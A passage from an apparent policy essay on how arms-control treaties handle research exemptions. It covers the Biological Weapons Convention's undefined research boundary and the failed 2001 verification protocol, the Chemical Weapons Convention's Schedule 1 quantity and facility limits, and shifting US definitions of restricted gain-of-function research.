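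But according to the US State Department's history of the convention, the talks were long held up by disagreement over whether to keep biological and chemical weapons in one treaty. Research had not been the obstacle. Governments also gave up little by signing. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, and Fred Iklé, the head of its arms control agency, said in 1974 that it had destroyed its entire stockpile. France's delegate complained that the treaty banned weapons "the use of which is unlikely in any case". A treaty that banned research aimed at production might therefore have passed nearly as quickly, especially since, like the actual convention, it would have had no inspectors.

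France abstained mainly because the treaty lacked international control, and it did not join until 1984. Several other states also regretted the lack of verification as soon as the talks ended in September 1971, according to The Trench's *Introduction to Historical Notes, Issue #3*. Adding research to the ban would have strengthened this complaint, because research is the hardest part of a weapons programme to check. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1975, but the Senate committee had held it back over a separate dispute about herbicides and tear gas.

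### Defensive research without a boundary

Because the treaty does not address research, it draws no line between defensive and offensive work. Scientists designing a vaccine or a detector may need to know how a germ spreads and how much of it causes illness, and a weapons designer needs the same information. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) described peaceful and military research on disease as "virtually indistinguishable".

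Leitenberg thought this too pessimistic. *Research and Development in (C)BW* (Leitenberg 1984) argued that outsiders can often classify a piece of research if they know the aims of the national programme it belongs to. It cited the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who said that during the Second World War it had been fairly easy to infer the direction of Germany's secret atomic research from its published science. Those guesses were right, but the people making them already knew what they were looking for. In a dispute over a biology laboratory, the two sides disagree about what the government's aim is. Leitenberg later conceded that this circularity "significantly undercut" his conclusion.

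In 1984 Richard Falk, an international lawyer, complained that a distinction based only on intent invited abuse and helped to hide it. Tom Dashiell, who worked on biological defence at the Pentagon, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to develop. He was probably right about a general definition, but in 1991 the parties to the convention agreed on one particular case. They declared that releasing germs or toxins in the open air, without a protective or other peaceful justification, was inconsistent with Article I. This declaration still relies on purpose, but outsiders might at least notice an open-air test.

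Sims suggested going back to the British clause. According to the University of Bradford notes, he proposed that the 2001 review conference declare that parties must not conduct research aimed at banned production. He accepted that it would still be unclear when a line of research became prohibited, but researchers would have to justify their work, instead of others having to prove it illegal. That would be a real gain inside a country with an honest regulator, but it would achieve much less between governments, because a government running a secret programme would supply a justification.

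### Soviet weapons and American models

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people developed, made and stockpiled biological weapons in military institutes and in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be civilian. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

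Stockpiling anthrax for war violates Article I on any reading, and a government that broke that promise would have broken a promise about research too, so the missing research clause is not to blame for this programme. But the omission did make the programme easier to hide. A Biopreparat institute could present itself as a vaccine laboratory, and foreign governments had no agreed description of legitimate research to compare it with. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, while their hosts insisted that the work was defensive.

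The American projects that The New York Times revealed on 4 September 2001 are a better test of the exemption, because the government acknowledged them and said they were lawful. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to understand the threat. The Pentagon had assembled a small plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It also planned to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine protected against it.

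The Bush administration argued that all three projects were legal because they were defensive. This was fairly convincing for the anthrax, since Article I allows small quantities of a germ for protective purposes, but less so for the bomb. Some officials had argued within the government that a bomb was a banned weapon whatever the reason for building it, while others thought that a defensive purpose made the model lawful. The wording of Article I's second paragraph supports either view. Critics also objected that the United States had not mentioned the projects in the yearly declarations that parties exchange about their defence programmes.

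Leitenberg also asked what evidence the United States could use to call another country's programme offensive if it could itself develop and test a munition for defensive reasons. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused Cuba of having "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but offered no evidence. Secretary of State Colin Powell then said only that Cuba had the capacity for such research, which Leitenberg thought was true of every country in Europe. Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open, but no international body sent inspectors.

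Twenty years later, Russia made similar accusations against the United States and Ukraine over research in Ukrainian laboratories. It called a formal consultative meeting of the parties in September 2022, but they reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, 2022). Russia then complained to the Security Council and proposed an investigative commission, which the Council voted down. Few governments found the allegations credible. Still, the convention gives an innocent laboratory no standard way to clear its name, which is a weakness.

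### From voluntary declarations to a draft protocol

The parties first tried to build confidence by exchanging information. In 1986 they agreed to report each year on matters such as research centres, and in 1991 they extended the reports to defence programmes and past offensive work. The commitment to report is only politically binding, and nobody checks the reports.

The 1991 conference also set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific standpoint. The group was not asked to decide which combination of measures governments would accept. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations and inspections. The experts concluded by consensus that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could strengthen the convention.

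That task fell to the Ad Hoc Group, which all parties could join and which began work in 1995. Its negotiating mandate called for measures that would cover "all relevant facilities and activities" and yet be "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). These aims conflict for research, because a laboratory can do relevant work in one room with ordinary equipment. Inspectors who want to cover all such work have to intrude on many harmless places.

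The group also argued about trade and technical cooperation in biology, which Article X of the convention encourages. Many developing countries wanted the protocol to promote both, and some wanted Western governments to relax their export controls. Records of the BWC Ad Hoc Group show that cooperation had its own coordinator, alongside those for definitions and compliance.

This bargaining may have weakened the text on verification. *Article IX*, by Kenyon, Pearson and Sims, reports that the first draft of the article on a new inspection organisation, in July 1997, mentioned "international verification of compliance" in brackets, the usual sign that states had not agreed. The phrase disappeared during 1998. The paper suggests that its removal was probably a side effect of Western efforts to limit how far the protocol promoted technical cooperation, not a separate decision about verification.

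In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a compromise text. It had three main parts:

- Declarations: governments would report on certain facilities, including those for biological defence, high-containment research and vaccine production.
- Visits: staff of the new organisation would visit a selection of declared facilities to see whether the declarations were accurate, and could help to clear up doubts about others.
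- Investigations: a government that suspected a violation could ask for inspectors to examine a suspect site or an unusual outbreak of disease.

A routine visit would therefore have tested a laboratory's declaration. If a government had declared an institute as a centre for vaccine research, the visitors could have checked whether its size, equipment, staff and safety measures fitted that description, but they would not have ruled on whether each experiment was lawful. Like Article I, the text thus avoided defining research. It relied on openness to make hidden weapons work riskier.

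### The American rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft. According to the statement that Dando and Whitby quote, the draft would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the negotiation.

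National security here meant mainly keeping biological defence work secret. A government that declares its defence projects and admits visitors may reveal which germs it cannot detect or which vaccines do not work. Mahley spoke six weeks before The New York Times published its report on the secret projects, and some critics suspected that Washington had opposed visits to protect those projects. The timing is only weak evidence for this, because the United States had been sceptical about visits for years.

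Defenders of the protocol replied that inspectors need not see everything. Under "managed access", the host negotiates what visitors may see and can cover equipment or withhold documents, provided that it answers the inspectors' questions in some other way. Walker (2000), in *Bioweapons protocol update*, writes that British officials pioneered the technique in 1989 and 1990 to check that Britain could accept intrusive inspections at its own nuclear weapons sites. Inspections that are tolerable there are probably tolerable at a vaccine laboratory. In biology, however, the secret may be the research itself. An inspector can still see enough when equipment is covered, but not when an experiment's purpose is hidden, because whether the work is legal under Article I depends on its purpose.

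Drug companies had a similar worry about trade secrets. A production strain can be very valuable, and a visitor could learn something useful from a sample or the layout of a plant. Companies also feared that a visit would make the public think they were under suspicion. Managed access addresses these concerns better than the worry about defence secrets, because a company can show that it makes a vaccine without revealing how. The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it had longer to get used to the idea.

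Mahley's other objection was that declarations and inspections had worked for many other weapons but were not "a workable structure for biological weapons". A small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ, clean its equipment and go back to legitimate work, so finding nothing on a visit proves very little. It might even help a cheat appear compliant. At an honest laboratory, inspectors might find equipment that a weapons programme could also use.

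Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's biological defence laboratory, and his colleagues at the University of Bradford thought this held the protocol to the wrong standard. They said its purpose was to increase openness and so, over time, to build confidence that states were complying, and never to provide full verification. In a paper of August 2001, they called the American rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". But this reply does not fully answer Mahley, who had also denied that partial openness was worth having when he said that the draft would not "enhance our confidence in compliance".

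The evidence on that point favours Pearson for large programmes. In 1993 American military intelligence compared weapons plants with legitimate ones on about forty characteristics, including funding, security, air pressure and waste treatment. Leitenberg judged that the list separated the two reasonably well. The visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 also recognised that they were seeing a weapons programme, despite their hosts' explanations. The protocol would have seriously hindered a state that wanted a Soviet-sized arsenal.

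On small-scale research, Mahley had the stronger argument. The military list describes facilities, and a laboratory that studies a dangerous germ for a vaccine may look exactly like one that studies it for a weapon. Visits could not have established the purpose of an experiment that looked legitimate, though they could have made a false declaration riskier to maintain, because staff might contradict each other or a visitor might ask for records that did not exist.

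In 2010, Mahley described other causes. He wrote that finishing the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that government agencies studied other countries' proposals and explained why they would not work, but nobody tried to develop alternatives. He also thought that too many Western delegations had used the chemical treaty as their model. His account suggests that the United States might have found an acceptable version if it had tried harder, though he had an interest in showing that the failure had causes beyond his own speech.

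Some other governments were less disappointed than they sounded. Dando and Whitby note that some states that had seemed to stall during the talks became keen supporters of verification once the United States had blocked it. The remaining states could have tried to conclude the protocol without the United States, just as supporters of a landmine ban concluded a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. They did not, perhaps because they saw no point in an inspection system that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

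The rejection also damaged the convention's regular meetings. Rissanen's *Calm After the Storm* (2001) describes the turmoil that an American "straight-talk" statement caused at the opening of a review conference in November 2001. On the last day the United States proposed to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year. The Bush administration offered its own proposals for strengthening the treaty. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, judged them "useful but inadequate".

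### The working group since 2022

For the next two decades the parties discussed laboratory safety, codes of conduct and disease surveillance, but did not negotiate about verification. That changed at the 2022 review conference, where the American delegation said that governments should explore measures to assure one another of compliance, "yes, including possible verification measures". The conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, said that no issue would be excluded, including legally binding measures.

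The working group's remit also covers scientific advice, national laws, help for countries under attack and cooperation in peaceful biology. Each camp can gain something from this broad agenda, but because the group decides by consensus, each can also block measures the others want. By December 2024 the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had assembled a package that would have created one mechanism for reviewing science and another for international cooperation, and continued the work on compliance and verification. The group failed to adopt it. The parties were still disputing whether to set up these bodies, and were far from deciding what an inspector could see in a research laboratory.

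In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help compare declarations with trade records, publications and satellite images but, as with Peierls's readers of German physics journals, it could show what a country was working on more easily than why.

The 2022 conference told the working group to try to finish by the end of 2025, and in any case before the next review conference, due no later than 2027. Dando and Whitby think rapid progress is unlikely given current international relations. They expect that seriously strengthening the convention will require declarations, visits and inspections, much as in 2001. Advances in biology have probably made that approach harder, since smaller teams can now do work that once needed a large institute.

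### How much of the failure research explains

The ban on biological weapons is hard to verify mainly because inspectors can't easily tell forbidden research from permitted research. If they could, visits would be much more useful, and governments would find it harder to argue that visits carry risks without benefits. Secrecy about defence also stems from the question of which research is allowed, because the secrets are largely the results of permitted research into offensive threats. Company secrecy has less to do with that question, since a vaccine maker would want to protect its production methods even if everyone agreed on which research was lawful.

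The dispute over research explains less of why the protocol failed in July 2001. The parties also disagreed about export controls and cooperation, American leaders gave the talks little attention, and the new administration distrusted several other treaties too. Negotiators never set the research question aside and then made progress, which would have been the clearest sign that it was the obstacle. A more willing American government could probably have accepted a modest system of declarations and visits that left research undefined.

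Keeping the British clause in 1971 would not have made much difference either. It would have strengthened the legal case against early weapons research, and might have made American officials more cautious about their model bomb. But the clause also judged research by its purpose and provided for no inspectors, so later negotiators would still have had to work out how to judge what an experiment was for.

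## The Chemical Weapons Convention: research allowed in limited quantities and places

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much of the most dangerous material a country may make for research and where it may make it, and it provides for inspectors. The negotiators of the earlier biological treaty had avoided setting such limits. Governments began signing the chemical treaty in January 1993. SIPRI (1997), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 162 signatures and 74 ratifications by mid-April 1997, two weeks before the treaty entered into force. A research exemption therefore doesn't have to stop a ban, but the talks took two decades, and delegates spent part of that time arguing about laboratories.

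### The permitted purposes

Article II of *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, begins with a purpose test much like the biological convention's. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian government's office for the treaty, explains that the condition on type and quantity protects against abuse of the condition on intent. For example, a government could claim that its nerve agent was for testing gas masks, but it could not plausibly need 500 tonnes for that purpose.

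Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful purposes, including industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the biological treaty, explicitly mentions research. It also bans the development of chemical weapons, so a scientist may study a nerve agent to find an antidote but not to design a better weapon. Parties must declare any laboratory or test site used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons.

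The convention's annexes set the quantity limits and sort the chemicals that matter most into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains known warfare agents and some of their immediate ingredients. According to UK government guidance (2016), these have little or no use for permitted purposes. The schedules determine what governments declare and what inspectors check, but the ban does not depend on them, because the definition in Article II covers every toxic chemical, listed or not.

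### The limits on Schedule 1

Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*) lets a country make and keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, not for industry or law enforcement. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether it makes them, imports them or takes them from old weapons.

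Production must normally take place at one "single small-scale facility" per country. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The equipment must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the plant, which makes it hard to disguise a factory as a laboratory.

Part VI allows production elsewhere in three cases. A country may use one further site to make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. With government approval, any number of other facilities may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes have nothing to declare and receive no routine inspections.

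Suppose a country has three laboratories. A university makes 60 g a year for research on poisoning, a drug company makes 4 kg for a cancer medicine, and a defence institute makes 40 kg to test masks and detectors.

| Laboratory | Where it may work | What the government declares | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, 60 g | Any laboratory | Nothing | None |
| Drug company, 4 kg | A facility the government has approved | Location, technical description, yearly report and forecast | Yes |
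| Defence institute, 40 kg | Only the single small-scale facility | The same, plus an equipment inventory, diagrams and production methods | Yes, including vessel sizes |

The government must make these declarations, so it has to collect the information from the company and the institute. It must describe a new facility at least 180 days before work starts and agree with the OPCW on how inspections will run. For each year, it sends a forecast 90 days before the year begins and a report within 90 days after it ends. At the drug company, inspectors check that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that none of the material has gone elsewhere. At the defence institute, they mainly check the amounts. The three laboratories together make about 44 kg, less than a twentieth of what the country is allowed to have.

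If the defence institute cut its production to 60 g, it would make as much as the university but would still have to work at one of the two declared protective sites and accept inspectors, because the exemption below 100 g doesn't cover protective work. The purpose test therefore still applies, and the treaty is strictest about small amounts when the people handling them work on defence. The quantity limits restrict how much harm a false statement of purpose can do.

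The exemption for small laboratories has a gap, because the 100 g limit applies to each facility and the treaty doesn't cap the number of facilities. Fifty university laboratories making 90 g each would produce 4.5 kg a year without having to declare any of it to the OPCW. The total would still count towards the country's one-tonne limit, but inspectors would have no routine way of knowing about it.

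### How the negotiators reached the numbers

The one-tonne limit and the single-facility rule came first. In private talks from 1976 to 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor production of the deadliest chemicals at a single small plant, according to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). The USSR's *Basic provisions of a convention on the prohibition of the development, production* (1982) brought the idea to the multilateral talks in Geneva in July 1982. It said that permitted quantities should be "minimal" and never more than one tonne per country. It did not explain the figure, a round number well above what most researchers need and well below what an army would want.

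The same paper accepted international inspections of that plant. Until then, the Soviet Union and its allies had resisted inspectors almost everywhere, so permitted production was one of the first areas where the two sides moved closer on verification.

The United States wanted more than one site. Its 1984 draft treaty would have let other approved establishments make laboratory quantities for research, medical or protective purposes. American negotiators argued that a single site was unrealistic and would interfere with civilian work, especially in the drug industry. Sweden was willing to consider extremely limited production. The Soviet Union and its allies, whose governments controlled most such research anyway, were opposed.

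They started to give way in 1987 and 1988, over nitrogen mustard, a poison that doctors also used against cancer. Once they had accepted that hospitals' suppliers could make it outside the single facility, they found it difficult to refuse small amounts of other listed chemicals. In spring 1989 the Americans and Soviets presented a joint scheme with separate rules for facilities making between 100 g and 10 kg a year and for laboratories making less than 100 g. The United States had already proposed the 10 kg figure. It also wanted a limit of 10 g a year for a special class of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, but the final treaty has no such class.

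Other figures took longer to settle. At the end of 1989 the delegates were still deciding between 1, 10 and 100 litres for the vessels in the single facility, and they eventually chose 100. These figures were negotiated, and scientists could have defended several others. That probably made agreement easier, because diplomats can settle on a number between two proposals. The cloning delegates had no middle position between permitting a cloned embryo and forbidding it.

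### Protective research and the chemical industry

Protective research was a difficult issue because defence scientists need real warfare agents to test their equipment, and a weapons programme needs the same agents and skills. The Soviet Union and its allies first wanted all such production in the single facility. Other delegations proposed allowing extra laboratories in each country, with suggestions ranging from one to 20. Some wanted to allow these laboratories only in countries that did not have the single facility. The final text allowed defence scientists one extra site, with a limit of 10 kg, but no exemption for small amounts.

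The delegates also disagreed about how to check laboratories making less than 100 g. The United States thought these laboratories needed no international verification. Sweden wanted governments at least to declare the ones doing protective work each year. The Soviet Union wanted governments to declare and approve all of them, but without routine inspections. Western governments feared that inspectors would hinder peaceful research and learn drug companies' secrets.

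Bernauer reports that many countries had a more basic objection. Inspecting small laboratories would mean verifying that nobody was developing chemical weapons, and they doubted that this was possible. Negotiators on biological weapons later faced the same problem. The chemical negotiators dealt with it by exempting civilian laboratories from inspection below 100 g, which they could do because the quantities were so small.

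The arguments over industry were larger. Thousands of ordinary factories make or use chemicals that a government could turn into weapons. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies therefore proposed banning commercial production of a family of compounds, but Western governments refused. Sweden suggested sorting chemicals by the risk they posed, with different rules for each category, and this became the basis of the convention's schedules.

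Companies worried about trade secrets, as vaccine makers later did. The negotiators responded with confidentiality rules and trial inspections. Eighteen countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Japan, submitted results from trials at their own industrial plants in 1988 and 1989. The trials revealed practical problems, such as how to define the part of a large plant that inspectors should visit. They also indicated that checking a company's records could reduce the need to take samples. West German factories had already been subject to similar inspections since 1956, under a European defence agreement.

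In September 1989 governments and industry representatives met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. By 1997 the American chemical manufacturers' association was urging the Senate to ratify it. It helps explain the industry's support that the strictest rules covered Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no commercial use, so the one-tonne ceiling did not restrict most companies. They had more reason to worry about the rules on ordinary chemicals, which set no production ceiling and rely on declarations and inspections.

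### What delayed the treaty

Disputes over inspection delayed the treaty much more than disputes over research did. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty without international inspectors, and Western governments rejected it. A government suspected of cheating could still refuse a visit under the Soviet paper of 1982. The American draft of 1984 required inspections of government sites with no right of refusal, and the Soviet side accepted this only in 1987. By 1991 the United States was proposing weaker inspections to protect its own secret sites.

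In June 1992, the committee's chairman summarised the remaining problems in an explanatory note, the *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Delegates had agreed on the special rules for Schedule 1 "for some time", the chairman wrote. They were still arguing about challenge inspections, in which one government demands a visit to a suspect site in another country. Some wanted to give the inspected government only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and someone had suggested six months. They also disagreed about which factories to monitor and whether parties could keep their export controls on chemicals.

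The delegates settled only part of the research question in 1989 and still agreed on little about laboratories making less than 100 g a year. They resolved the rest some time before the chairman wrote his note, but the disputes over inspection and export controls lasted longer.

Concerns about inspection may have been partly a pretext. Bernauer was sceptical of the official reasons for treating chemical weapons separately from biological ones in 1971, and noted that many observers thought armies didn't want to give up weapons they considered useful. The United States was still producing new chemical weapons in 1989, when it refused a Soviet proposal that both countries stop at once. Better relations between the superpowers probably did more to finish the treaty than clever drafting, because they made inspections acceptable to Moscow. Without inspections, nobody would have checked whether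 countries kept to the limits on research.

### Poisons outside the lists

A list of chemicals covers only those its drafters know about and are willing to name. In September 1992, within weeks of the negotiators finishing the text, the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly described a secret Soviet programme to create new nerve agents, later known as Novichoks. Making them as weapons was illegal under Article II once the treaty was in force, but because they were not in Schedule 1, the one-tonne ceiling, the single-facility rule and the declarations under Part VI did not apply. A government could have made them in any laboratory and claimed the work was for protective purposes.

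In 1989 the negotiators discussed a fourth schedule for highly lethal chemicals that nobody had yet used as weapons, but could not agree on it. Governments later hesitated to add the new agents to the treaty's schedules, partly because a public list would show others what to make.

That changed after March 2018, when someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. In November 2019 the parties agreed by consensus to add several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, based on one proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another by Russia. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 23 years after the treaty did. When the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill that August, OPCW-designated laboratories found a poison in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list.

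Numerical limits are therefore weakest against the research that matters most for future weapons. A government that discovers a new agent faces no limit on its quantity until other governments find out and agree to set one. The purpose test in Article II still applies in the meantime, so the treaty's ban does not depend on the agent being listed.

### Drugs for the police

The exemption for law enforcement created a different kind of loophole. The Soviet paper of 1982 already included this exemption. A draft in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) allowed "domestic law enforcement purposes". Another clause, bracketed because delegates had not agreed on it, would have limited police to non-lethal chemicals that the parties had jointly approved. The final treaty has no approval procedure. It permits "law enforcement" without defining it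 and gives domestic riot control as one example.

Tear gas is fairly well regulated. The treaty defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose effects wear off soon after exposure, bans them as a method of warfare and makes governments declare which ones they hold, though not how much. But the treaty also permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government could claim the right to develop stronger drugs for its police. In the 1992 note, the chairman warned that irritants might develop into a new generation of non-lethal chemical weapons. Governments cannot use Schedule 1 chemicals for such work, because law enforcement is not among the purposes in Part VI, but most drugs that act on the brain are not in Schedule 1.

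The danger became obvious in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement, and the treaty contained no clear text that other governments could cite to contradict it.

In December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that the convention's exemption for law enforcement does not cover the use of aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system. Russia was among those opposed. By implication, laboratories may not develop such aerosols for the police. But hospitals need the same drugs as anaesthetics and painkillers, and researchers may study them. The decision sets no quantity limits and requires no declarations, so anyone checking a laboratory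 would again have to ask what its work was for. The states that voted against the understanding may also deny that it binds them.

### Why numbers worked here

A quantity limit, like the computing thresholds in proposals on AI, needs something that can be counted, and the amount has to track the danger. Chemical weapons fit well because armies needed them in bulk, while researchers need only grams or kilograms. Parties to the treaty declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student conferences. The one-tonne ceiling prevents a party from openly keeping an arsenal under the name of research, but it does not protect against a single attack, since a tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people.

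Quantity limits work less well for germs, because germs multiply. A laboratory can keep a tiny sample for years and grow a large quantity from it when needed, so limiting what it holds today does little to limit what it could have next month. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, do not multiply, and Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty sets limits for two of them. In 1992 some delegates wanted to list botulinum toxin too, pointing out that the biological treaty had no verification system. Their proposal failed, but it was workable, since inspectors can weigh a toxin like any other chemical.

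Legitimate users also had little need for the most strictly limited chemicals. Medical researchers and vaccine makers, however, often work with the same germs a weapons programme would choose, so similar limits on germs would restrict far more ordinary work. This is partly why the drug industry was harder to persuade in 2001 than the chemical industry had been.

Unlike the biological treaty, the chemical treaty has a permanent inspectorate to check quantities. Governments could have chosen to create a biological inspectorate, but they could not change how germs grow. Its inspectors would also have had less to measure, because the biological treaty has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's one-tonne limit per country.

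The chemical inspectorate is also limited, because its routine visits check only declared sites and so don't reach secret laboratories. No party requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although delegates had spent a long time arguing over the rules for one. The numerical exemption works best for governments that declare their research honestly and want others to be able to confirm it. If a government hides a programme, the limit matters mainly because it makes discovery more damaging, since an undeclared stock of several kilograms is a violation whatever the government says it is for.

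## Gain-of-function research: a restriction whose definition keeps changing

The quantity limits that made a research exemption workable for chemical weapons would not help with a germ that spreads from person to person, because one infected laboratory worker could start an epidemic.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, such as altering bacteria so that they produce insulin. The dispute concerns experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. People fear this research itself because an altered virus could escape from the laboratory, whatever the scientists intended. A ban on a weapon can begin when someone produces or deploys it, but a restriction on this research has to apply to the experiments, so officials have to define which ones it covers.

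The United States has been trying to restrict gain-of-function research since 2014, mostly by setting conditions on federal research money. Officials have changed the definition with almost every new policy. The term "gain of function" is itself hard to define because it came out of policy debates and isn't strictly scientific, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out.

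### Two pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. An American advisory board first wanted the journals to leave out the details, then accepted revised papers, which appeared in 2012.

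Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They did not resume until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Because the researchers decided for themselves what to stop, they didn't need a precise definition, but nobody could enforce the pause.

The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox samples. It withheld new money from projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. The pause at first stopped about 20 projects, including some that critics had not meant to target. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, for example, so researchers had to adapt the virus to mice before they could test drugs and vaccines on them. Over the next three years the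 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, let roughly half of the projects resume.

The government itself had judged that a definition limited to three viruses covered too much research, while critics thought it also left out work that should have been covered. During the pause, NIH continued to fund gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition.

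### Review instead of a pause

In December 2017 a review framework replaced the pause. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), NIH and other agencies were supposed to flag grant applications for experiments that could produce a new pandemic. A panel at the health department would then weigh the risks and benefits. The framework covered any pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them very ill. It had explicit research exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance of natural viruses.

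Britschgi reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of projects and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. One reason was that the agencies decided which projects to send. Outsiders could not judge the panel's work because all its members were government experts and, according to CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*, the department did not publish their names.

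The Biden administration's May 2024 policy was meant to fix some of this. It had two levels of review, one for dangerous pathogens in general and a stricter one for those that might cause a pandemic. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) notes that broad categories replaced a short list of pathogens and that the policy also covered threats to crops and livestock. It was still narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the *Science* report republished in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new ones deserved an A minus. He found them much clearer but regretted that the public would learn few details about risky projects.

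The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but nobody found out whether it worked. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### The definitions side by side

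| Rule | Pathogens covered | Effects that count | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, September 2014 | 15 on a list | Seven outcomes, such as greater harm or resistance to treatment | Review |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm to mammals, or easier spread among them by air | No new federal money |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Any that could cause a severe pandemic | Easier spread or more severe disease; vaccine and surveillance work exempt | Review by a health department panel |
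| Policy of May 2024 | Broad categories, including threats to crops and livestock | Adds evading immunity and reviving extinct pathogens to the pandemic review | Two levels of review; never took effect |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven outcomes again | Suspension until a new policy |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, with mirror organisms expressly included | The same seven, with one extended to animals and plants | Ban on federal funding |

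The dual-use policy in the first row, which The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported, dealt with research that someone could misuse as a weapon, and it ran alongside the pause. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2025 order and the 2026 policy. But in 2014 the list applied to 15 pathogens and led to a review, while in 2026 officials applied it to every pathogen and attached a ban.

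A broad definition is workable when officials use it only to select projects for further review, because an unnecessary review means some weeks of delay and some paperwork. The same definition is much harsher when it determines which projects are prohibited. The 2026 policy also dropped the outright 2017 exemptions for vaccines and surveillance. Officials instead declared that they were not prohibiting the development of "essential medical products", and in a footnote told reviewers to weigh such benefits against the possible harm.

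### The missed deadline

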